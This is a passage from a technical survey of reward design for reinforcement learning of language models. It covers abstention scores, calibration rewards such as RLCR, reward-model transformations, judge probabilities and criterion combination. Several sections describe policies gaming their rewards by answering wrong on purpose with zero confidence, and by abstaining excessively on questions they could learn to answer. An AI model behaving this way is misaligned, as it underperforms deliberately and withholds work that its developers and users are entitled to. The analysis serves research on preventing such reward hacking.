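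A high threshold requires an accurate grader. If the grader rejects one correct answer in ten, perhaps because of unexpected wording, then at a threshold of 90% an answer that is certain to be correct scores $0.9 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$ on average, so the policy gains nothing by answering.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which varies between uses. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. In the later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they tested this with 4,326 factual questions on four models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). All four abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model's average score was negative, so it would have scored higher by never answering. Telling a model the threshold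 therefore doesn't replace training it to judge its own chances. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold, and that a choice between correct, incorrect and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess".

### Three-valued scores in training

Wei and colleagues trained models with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. They trained the models with GRPO on questions from the CRAG benchmark and tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table shows averages over the four sets for two of their set-ups, one where the model received documents found by a search and one where it relied on memory.

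| Model | Score in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, from memory | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Training with the three-valued score greatly reduced wrong answers but also lost some correct ones. The Llama model trained on the binary score gave 7.8 percentage points more correct answers and 28.9 points more wrong ones than the Llama model trained on the three-valued score. If these extra answers are the ones that the three-valued model withheld, about 21% of them were correct. For Qwen, the figure is 15%. Both are well below 50%, so most of the abstentions scored better than answering would have.

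Whether a model abstains too much depends on the threshold its developer wants. With 1 and −1 for correct and wrong answers, a reward of $a$ for abstaining sets the threshold at $(1+a)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values of $a$ with the Llama model on CRAG:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
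| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that scoring an abstention at 0 is best and that +0.5 causes excessive abstention. But their main measure is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 against 49.2.

A more serious risk is that the policy stops attempting questions it could have learned to answer. With scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, GRPO gives an abstention a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group. Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time and more practice would raise this to 90%. Early in training, most groups push it towards abstaining. Once it always abstains on that problem, all the rewards in each group are equal, so GRPO gives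 it no signal to start answering again. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern and recommends abstention rewards mainly for teaching a model to abstain, not for improving its accuracy.

Fixed labels can cause even more abstention. Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning for comparison, a supervised method that trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it failed in all of 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG, one model abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before R-Tuning. When trained with the three-valued score instead, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%. Wei and colleagues also tried such labels in reinforcement learning, by rewarding abstention on the questions the model had always failed, but this didn't improve on the three-valued score. They attribute this to the labels going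 out of date as the model learns.

### Scoring a stated probability

An abstention shows only that the policy's confidence is below one threshold. If the policy states a probability $q$ with each answer, users can apply their own thresholds, but the score must then make honesty the best strategy. A *proper scoring rule* does this because its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one.

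Many natural formulas fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between $q$ and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy that is right 60% of the time then loses 0.48 on average by saying 60% and only 0.40 by saying 100%, so it should exaggerate. Squaring the distance fixes this. The result is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced for weather forecasts in 1950. Its expected value is

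$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $q = p$.

The Brier score can't serve as the whole reward, because an answer that is sure to be wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, has no error at all. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this score alone, its accuracy fell to zero. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the squared error from a score of 1 or 0 for correctness. The expected reward is then

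$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

A policy that is right 60% of the time scores 0.36 on average if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. If it states its true probability of being correct, $p$, it scores $p^2$ on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

This reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that averaging such penalties over many thresholds produces scores for stated confidence. For RLCR, suppose a grader draws $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$, treats the response as an abstention if $q$ is below $t$, and otherwise gives 1 or $-t/(1-t)$. The average rewards for a correct and a wrong answer are

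$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2,$$

exactly the rewards that RLCR gives.

### When a deliberate error pays

Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error. The logarithmic rule, which gives $\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is proper but has no lower limit. The table shows the expected reward of an honest policy when the grader adds different rules to the correctness score.

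| Chance of being correct | Minus squared error | Minus twice the squared error | Plus logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic rule, an honest answer with an even chance of being correct earns about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. The deliberate error earns more whenever the probability $p$ that the policy's best answer is correct is below about 65%. Giving correctness a larger weight $\lambda$ lowers this threshold but doesn't eliminate it, because the slope of the honest reward in $p$ is $\lambda + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is negative for small enough $p$, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

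Damani and colleagues show that if the scoring rule for confidence is bounded, a large enough finite weight on correctness removes the incentive for deliberate errors. The squared error can have at most the same weight as correctness. At twice that weight, a model scores higher by answering wrong on purpose whenever its best answer has less than an even chance of being correct. The logarithmic rule also becomes usable if the grader bounds it. Tan and colleagues calculate that the incentive disappears when the logarithmic score has a weight of about 0.19 and confidences are limited to between roughly 0.5% and 99.5%.

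### Results of training for calibration

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence. One version was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model would often have reason to be unsure. The other was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math. The team used GRPO without its division by the standard deviation.

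The table gives accuracy and calibration error. Answers were sorted into ten bins by stated confidence, and the calibration error is the average gap between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers. The HotpotQA models were also tested on six sets of questions from other domains, and the Big-Math models on five.

| Training data | Reward | Correct | Error | Correct, other domains | Error, other domains |
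|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness, with separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math | None | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| | Correctness, with separate classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
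| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Comparing it with the correctness reward overstates its benefit, though, because the model trained on correctness alone wasn't trained to state its confidence. A stronger baseline is the classifier, a second model of the same size that estimates whether each answer is correct. The team could safely train it with the logarithmic rule because it doesn't choose the answers. RLCR matched or beat the classifier on calibration error while using only one model.

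Confidences can have a low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a policy that is right 60% of the time could give every answer 60% confidence. A better measure of separation is how often a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On mathematics, this figure was 67% for RLCR and 78% for the classifier, compared with 50% for chance. In other domains, an average error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still too large for a user to rely on the stated percentages.

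The written analysis lengthened HotpotQA responses from 92 tokens to 249 on average. Without it, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis barely helped, leaving its error at 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The method also reduced the error on OLMo 2 7B from 0.38 to 0.09, but on Qwen 3 8B only from 0.36 to 0.23.

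### Replications and criticism

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with three smaller models and found that deliberate errors occur in practice. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen 2.5 3B on HotpotQA questions with randomly removed paragraphs and on the easier mathematics problems in the DeepMath dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
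|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Minus squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Plus logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With twice the squared error, the policy gave up on all of DeepMath. On HotpotQA, it gave up mostly on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of its responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. However, on HotpotQA with no paragraphs removed, accuracy was between 64.7% and 65.7% with all four rewards, so a test on one data set can miss the problem.

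This may help explain why Damani and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained their larger model on HotpotQA with the logarithmic rule. Their test questions included both relevant paragraphs, so the model had less to gain from giving up, and it answered 59.5% correctly. But in an artificial task where it had to predict random draws and was usually unsure, the same rule led it to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time.

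A sound incentive doesn't guarantee good training either. One of Tan and colleagues' other rewards met all their conditions for preventing deliberate errors, but accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems was only 33.1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that RLCR's guarantee assumes training reaches the global optimum.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues against training for accuracy and calibration together. It proves that when a policy is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy partly opposes the one that improves calibration. The proof assumes that confident responses are more often correct, so making correct responses more likely also makes confident ones more likely, while better calibration requires less confidence. This conflict concerns single updates and doesn't rule out improving both over a whole run. Damani and colleagues tried separating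 the goals by starting from a model already trained for accuracy and applying the squared error only to its analysis and confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA was practically the same as with RLCR, at 62.0%, but the calibration error was 0.08 instead of 0.03.

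## How does a learned grader's output become a reward?

A reward model outputs a number, but the number has no natural zero and no fixed unit of quality. A judge outputs words, which the developer has to convert into a number. The choice of conversion affects what the policy learns.

### What a reward model's number means

The people who compare pairs of responses to train a reward model disagree and make mistakes, so the standard model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, treats each choice as partly random. The probability that response $y$ beats response $y'$ is

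$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's output and $\sigma$, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. If the two outputs are equal, each response has an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher one a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, set out how training follows from this formula. It minimizes

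$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\right)\right],$$

where $y^+$ is the response that the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. A pair with a gap of 2 in the right direction adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with the same gap in the wrong direction adds 2.13.

The grader's training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. This means a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 2 on another, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that a response is mediocre. GRPO cancels such an offset, but if the developer first caps the raw scores or applies a curve to them, the offset determines where each prompt's scores fall relative to the cap or along the curve.

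The gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person would choose one over the other, not how much better that response is. If nearly everyone prefers a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, the gap should be large, although the improvement is small. If people always agree about some kind of pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap's final size depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values.

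### The probability of beating a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation of the reward model's output from a definition of the goal. They assume that every response is either good or not, and they want a policy that reweights the starting policy's responses by their probability of being good:

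$$\pi_{\mathrm{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy for a reward $u$ with a KL penalty, derived earlier, is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp(u(x,y)/\beta)$. If $u(x,y) = \log p(\text{good} \mid x,y)$, this becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x,y)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ equal to 1, that is proportional to the distribution of the starting policy's responses once the bad ones are excluded.

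They then define a response as good if it would beat a chosen reference response to the same prompt. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x))$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the reward model's output for the reference. The reward for training is therefore

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right).$$

Subtracting $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancels the arbitrary offset of each prompt. Far below the reference, $u$ is almost equal to $r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so an improvement counts as much as it does with raw scores. Above the reference, the curve flattens towards a maximum of 0.

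Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference. With raw scores and $\beta$ equal to 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10. With the transformed scores, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises these factors to about 11 billion and 1.09. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it can't, the large shift under raw scores mostly reflects noise.

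The reference sets the point where the reward begins to level off. If it is too low, the policy stops improving early, and if it is too high, the transformed scores behave like raw ones. For harmlessness, the team used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they drew 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores.

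The experiments used models that are small by today's standards. The policy was a PaLM 2 model, and the reward models had 220 million parameters. The team trained policies with PPO at many strengths of the KL penalty, so they could compare policies that had moved equally far from the starting model. At every distance, policies trained on the transformed scores beat the starting model's responses more often than policies trained on the untransformed scores, according to both a larger reward model and a separate judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the smaller one's errors. Policies trained on the transformed scores also relied less on two habits that the reward models overrated, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

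Neither step of the transformation helped by itself. Subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, as expected, because the reference is the same for every response to a given prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid alone gave worse results than the raw scores, because a fixed reference of 0 has no meaning when each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary offset.

### Adding up several reward models

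The same definition leads to a rule for combining reward models. Suppose a response should be good in each of $n$ properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judgements are independent, the probability that all of them are favourable is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\left(r_i(x,y) - r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}(x)\right).$$

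Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties with one that does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The raw gaps add up to about 4.39 for each response, so training with raw scores doesn't distinguish between them. The probability of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the balanced response and about 0.45 for the other. With the transformed scores and $\beta$ equal to 1, training therefore multiplies the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by 1.8.

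The independence assumption applies to a given prompt and response. Helpfulness and harmlessness may be correlated across responses, but once the response is fixed, a favourable judgement on one must not make a favourable judgement on the other more likely. Two reward models that measure nearly the same thing break this assumption. If each gives a response a 70% chance of passing, the true chance of passing both is close to 70%, but the formula gives 49% because it counts the same property twice.

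In the combined experiment, a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting policy's median on both properties. Summing transformed scores produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores. This was also true when the team picked the best of up to 191 responses from the starting policy, where there is little room for reward hacking. The team attributes that gain to the requirement that both properties be good. They adjusted the references instead of using weights. Lowering the reference for one property makes its reward level off sooner, so training then concentrates on the other.

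### Using the probability itself

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward or PAR, samples $M$ reference responses from the starting policy and averages the sigmoid of the gaps:

$$u(x,y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x, y_{\mathrm{ref}}^m)\right).$$

This reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a response beats a typical one from the starting policy. Fu and colleagues chose it because it has fixed limits and rises quickly at first before leveling off, two properties they had found to matter in experiments. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its first responses have gaps near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

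The table shows both rewards for a single reference and their slopes, which measure how much a small improvement adds to the reward. With raw scores, the slope is always 1.

| Gap to the reference | Sigmoid | Slope | Log-sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
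| +4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The two rewards behave similarly well above the reference but very differently below it. Raising a very poor response from −4 to −3 increases the log-sigmoid reward about two and a half times as much as raising an average response from 0 to 1. With the sigmoid, improving the average response increases the reward about eight times as much as improving the poor one. Even a disastrous response gets at most 0.5 less than an average one under the sigmoid, so the log-sigmoid suits a developer who wants few terrible responses. The sigmoid suits one who wants to win as many comparisons as possible.

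Fu and colleagues compared several transformations by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO. The table gives the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the score out of 10 on MT-Bench. A judge assessed the responses on both benchmarks.

| Reward | AlpacaEval wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardized with running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
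| Clipped at one deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Standardizing and clipping failed completely. Any limits they set follow the running mean, so those limits rise with the scores. Rescaling by the lowest and highest scores so far worked almost as well as PAR over one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second pass while PAR's stayed high.

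The comparison is less informative about the logarithm because the log-sigmoid and PAR runs differ in both the curve and the reference. The log-sigmoid run used the 85th percentile as its reference, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues recommend, while PAR used ordinary responses. All runs also used the same weak KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.005. Raw scores span a wider range, so they pull the policy further from its starting point at the same $\beta$. In another run with raw scores, raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but improved the win rate.

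One reference response worked about as well as ten, while a sigmoid without any reference did much worse. The reward model's implied chance of winning matched the judge's win rate fairly well up to about 0.8, but higher values were less reliable. The sigmoid only partly corrects for this, because its slope at 0.8 is still 64% of its maximum.

PAR's benefit varied with the algorithm and the model. With PPO, Gemma 2 9B's win rate fell to zero when trained on raw scores, while PAR kept training stable. The gains were smaller with GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B ended with a win rate of about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores, but Qwen3 4B did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR mainly helps PPO's second network, which predicts extreme rewards poorly and which GRPO doesn't use. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also undo part of PAR's flattening.

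They also prove that PAR limits the variance of the total discounted reward to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the experiments are better evidence of stability than the theorem. PAR's best checkpoint was not much better than the best one trained with raw scores, but performance stays high for longer with PAR, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

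### Reading a number from a judge

The simplest way to get a number from a judge is to have it write a verdict or a rating and extract that from the text. But a language model calculates a probability for every possible token before it writes one, so the reward can instead be an average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a judge rates two essays on a scale from 1 to 9. For both essays, it gives 7 a probability of 60%, but the remaining 40% goes to 8 for the first essay and to 5 for the second. If the judge writes the most likely rating, both essays get 7. The weighted averages are 7.4 and 6.2, a difference that the policy could learn from.

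In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared these ways of reading a score using four judge models, the strongest being GPT-4o. They tested the judges on pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one, and gave half a point for a tie. The average beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated responses one at a time without first writing out their reasoning, using the average instead of the most likely rating raised accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

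Ties explain most of the difference. On the nine-point scale, the most likely rating was the same for both responses in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. Among those pairs, the average was higher for the better response about 70% of the time. A scale of 1 to 99 reduced Llama's ties to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%, because judges tend to use a few numbers more than others on any scale. On that longer scale, averages rounded to whole numbers tied in only 3% and 7% of pairs. If a judge's provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a developer can estimate the average by sampling the rating several times, which costs more.

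When the judges rated responses on the scale and the researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by probability, leaving out written reasoning gave more accurate scores in 30 of 40 comparisons. Once a judge has written an argument for one rating, it puts nearly all the probability on that rating, so the average contains little more information than the written number. When GPT-4o rated responses individually on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its rating distribution was 0.10 of the scale without reasoning and 0.04 with it. The researchers tried only one reasoning prompt per setting and didn't average over several chains of reasoning. They also used no judges trained for long reasoning, so the result may not hold for current models.

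A judge can also compare two responses and choose the better one. The order of the responses affects its choice, so developers usually run the comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when it comes second. The two written verdicts contradict each other and produce a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives A 65%, which reflects the judge's much greater confidence in the first verdict. With Llama 3.1 8B and three possible verdicts, averaging before choosing a verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. Offering more verdicts didn't help, as accuracy with averaging was 74.2% with two options and 70.0% with five.

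GPT-4o, the strongest judge, reached 90.5% accuracy by comparing responses without written reasoning, against 88.0% by rating them separately. The smaller judges usually did better with separate ratings, and some could hardly compare responses at all without reasoning. Comparison also takes more calls to the judge. For a group of eight responses, separate ratings take eight calls, comparing each response with one reference in both orders takes 16, and comparing all pairs in both orders takes 56. Wang, Zhang and Choi didn't train any policy on these scores, so they didn't test whether more accurate scores lead to a better model.

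### Soft verdicts with a reference answer

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's probabilities in training. The judge checks whether the last step of a response matches an expert-written reference answer and replies only yes or no. The binary reward is 1 for yes and 0 for no, while the soft reward is the probability of yes. If the judge samples its verdict and gives no probability to other replies, the soft reward equals the average of the binary reward over many verdicts, so it removes the randomness of a single verdict without changing the policy's average reward.

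Judges are more consistent when they have a reference answer. On university exam questions, the verdicts of Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa above 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts made little difference. Agreement was lower when two PAR researchers compared 200 pairs of chat responses without reference answers. Their kappa was 0.53 with each other, and each had a kappa of 0.45 with the judge. High agreement doesn't guarantee correct verdicts, because two judges can make the same mistakes.

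Su and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 30,000 exam questions from many subjects. To grade its answers, they used either the 72-billion-parameter judge or a 7-billion-parameter judge that they had trained on 160,000 of the larger judge's verdicts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 6,000 test questions. Before this training, the model scored 15.0%.

| Algorithm | 72B judge, binary | 72B judge, soft | 7B judge, binary | 7B judge, soft |
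|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| RLOO | 28.4 | 30.6 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| REINFORCE++ | 30.3 | 28.8 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

The soft reward helped with two algorithms but not with REINFORCE++, a variant of one of them. On school mathematics, binary and soft rewards never differed by more than one point, probably because the judge gave its verdicts there with very high confidence. The 72-billion-parameter judge also graded the test, so some of the improvement may come from answers that suit this judge rather than from more correct answers.

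Among fixed rules, a graded score did much worse than a binary one. The binary rule checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, and the graded rule measured the word overlap between them. With RLOO, the model scored 26.3% on the exam questions with the binary rule and 16.6% with the graded one. Like token F1, the overlap score penalizes extra words in a correct answer. As the number of training examples rose from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with the binary rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while accuracy with binary verdicts from the 7-billion-parameter judge rose from 30.8% to 35.0%.

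### The policy's own probability as a reward

When a reference answer exists, the policy itself can act as the grader. It writes its reasoning, $z$, and an answer. The training software replaces that answer with the reference answer, $a^*$, and calculates the probability the policy assigns to it after the same reasoning. Good reasoning should make the reference answer more likely. The calculation takes one pass through the policy and needs no separate judge.

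The reward can be the probability $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$, as in VeriFree, a method from 2025. This is the chance that the policy would write exactly the reference answer after that reasoning. On average, it equals a binary reward for an exact match, but with less noise. The alternative is its logarithm,

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z) = \sum_{t=1}^{|a^*|} \log \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t}),$$

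which *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses to add detail to a binary score.

The difference between rewarding the probability and rewarding its logarithm is greatest for long answers. If the policy gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. At 0.8 per token, it is about 0.0000000002. Both rewards are practically zero, so the policy gains almost nothing from the better reasoning. The logarithms, −10.5 and −22.3, differ by about 12.

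Either reward depends on the weights that training is changing, unlike the output of a separate grader. The gradient for the logarithm therefore has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\right].$$

The first part makes helpful reasoning more likely. The second is ordinary supervised training on the reference answer.

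*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two models with 3 billion parameters. The table shows results on two sets of mathematics problems with short answers. Each cell gives the percentage correct when the model always writes the most likely next token of its answer, followed by the percentage correct when it samples from its probabilities.

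| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

Models trained with the different rewards score about the same when they give their most likely answer. When answers are sampled, models trained with the log-probability reward score 7 to 13 points lower than those trained with the binary reward. This is because the log-probability reward, like the logarithmic rule for stated confidence, is highest when the policy's probabilities match the actual chances. Suppose the reasoning leaves a 60% chance that the answer is 4 and a 40% chance that it is 6.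 The probability reward is highest if the policy always answers 4, which is right 60% of the time. The log-probability reward is highest if the policy keeps its probabilities at 60% and 40%, and a sampled answer is then right only 52% of the time. A developer who uses the log-probability reward should therefore have the finished model give its most likely answer.

On long answers, the probability reward failed as expected. The researchers trained on mathematical proofs and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference text a higher probability. Llama's perplexity stayed at 3.62 with the probability reward and fell to 3.04 with the log-probability reward, but supervised training without any reasoning also reached 3.04. With the log-probability reward, the policy had cut its reasoning from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, so the training had become essentially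 supervised. Early in training, shorter reasoning was correlated with a higher log-probability, which may have started the collapse. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning prevented the collapse but made the results worse.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that only the log-probability works well for both short and long answers. Their figures support this less clearly than they claim, because the mean token probability came close on both, with a perplexity of 3.05 on the proofs. *RLPR* (2025) introduced a reward based on mean token probability because multiplying the probabilities made the score too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. If an answer's four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their geometric mean is 0.29 and their ordinary mean is 0.68. The ordinary mean reduces the penalty when the reference uses an unexpected synonym, but it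 does the same when the unlikely token is the name or number that the question asked for.

Some methods divide the log-probability by the length of the reference answer. With a single reference per prompt, this only changes how much each prompt counts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that change. Dividing by length matters more when a prompt has several acceptable answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the highest length-adjusted value among equivalent references, so the policy doesn't lose reward for assigning more probability to a different wording. The method also recalculates the value after each reasoning step. For eight responses of ten steps each, that takes about 80 calculations per prompt for each reference answer.

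## How are several criteria combined into one score?

A response usually has to be good in several ways, but the training algorithm needs a single number. The rule that combines the scores determines how far strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. Suppose a grader scores two medical answers for helpfulness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for accuracy, and answer B gets 0.5 for both.

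| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | neither |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Gate: helpfulness counts only if accuracy is at least 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

Adding the criteria together fixes the rate at which a gain on one makes up for a loss on another. In an unweighted sum, a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness always offsets a loss of 0.1 in accuracy, however accurate or helpful the response already is. Weights change this rate but keep it constant.

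When scores are multiplied, the rate at which one criterion trades off against another depends on their current scores. Raising A's accuracy from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising its helpfulness from 0.9 to 1 adds only 11%. Multiplying requires scores with a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to one of them changes the trade-off. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the summed log-probabilities of the previous section act as a logical AND.

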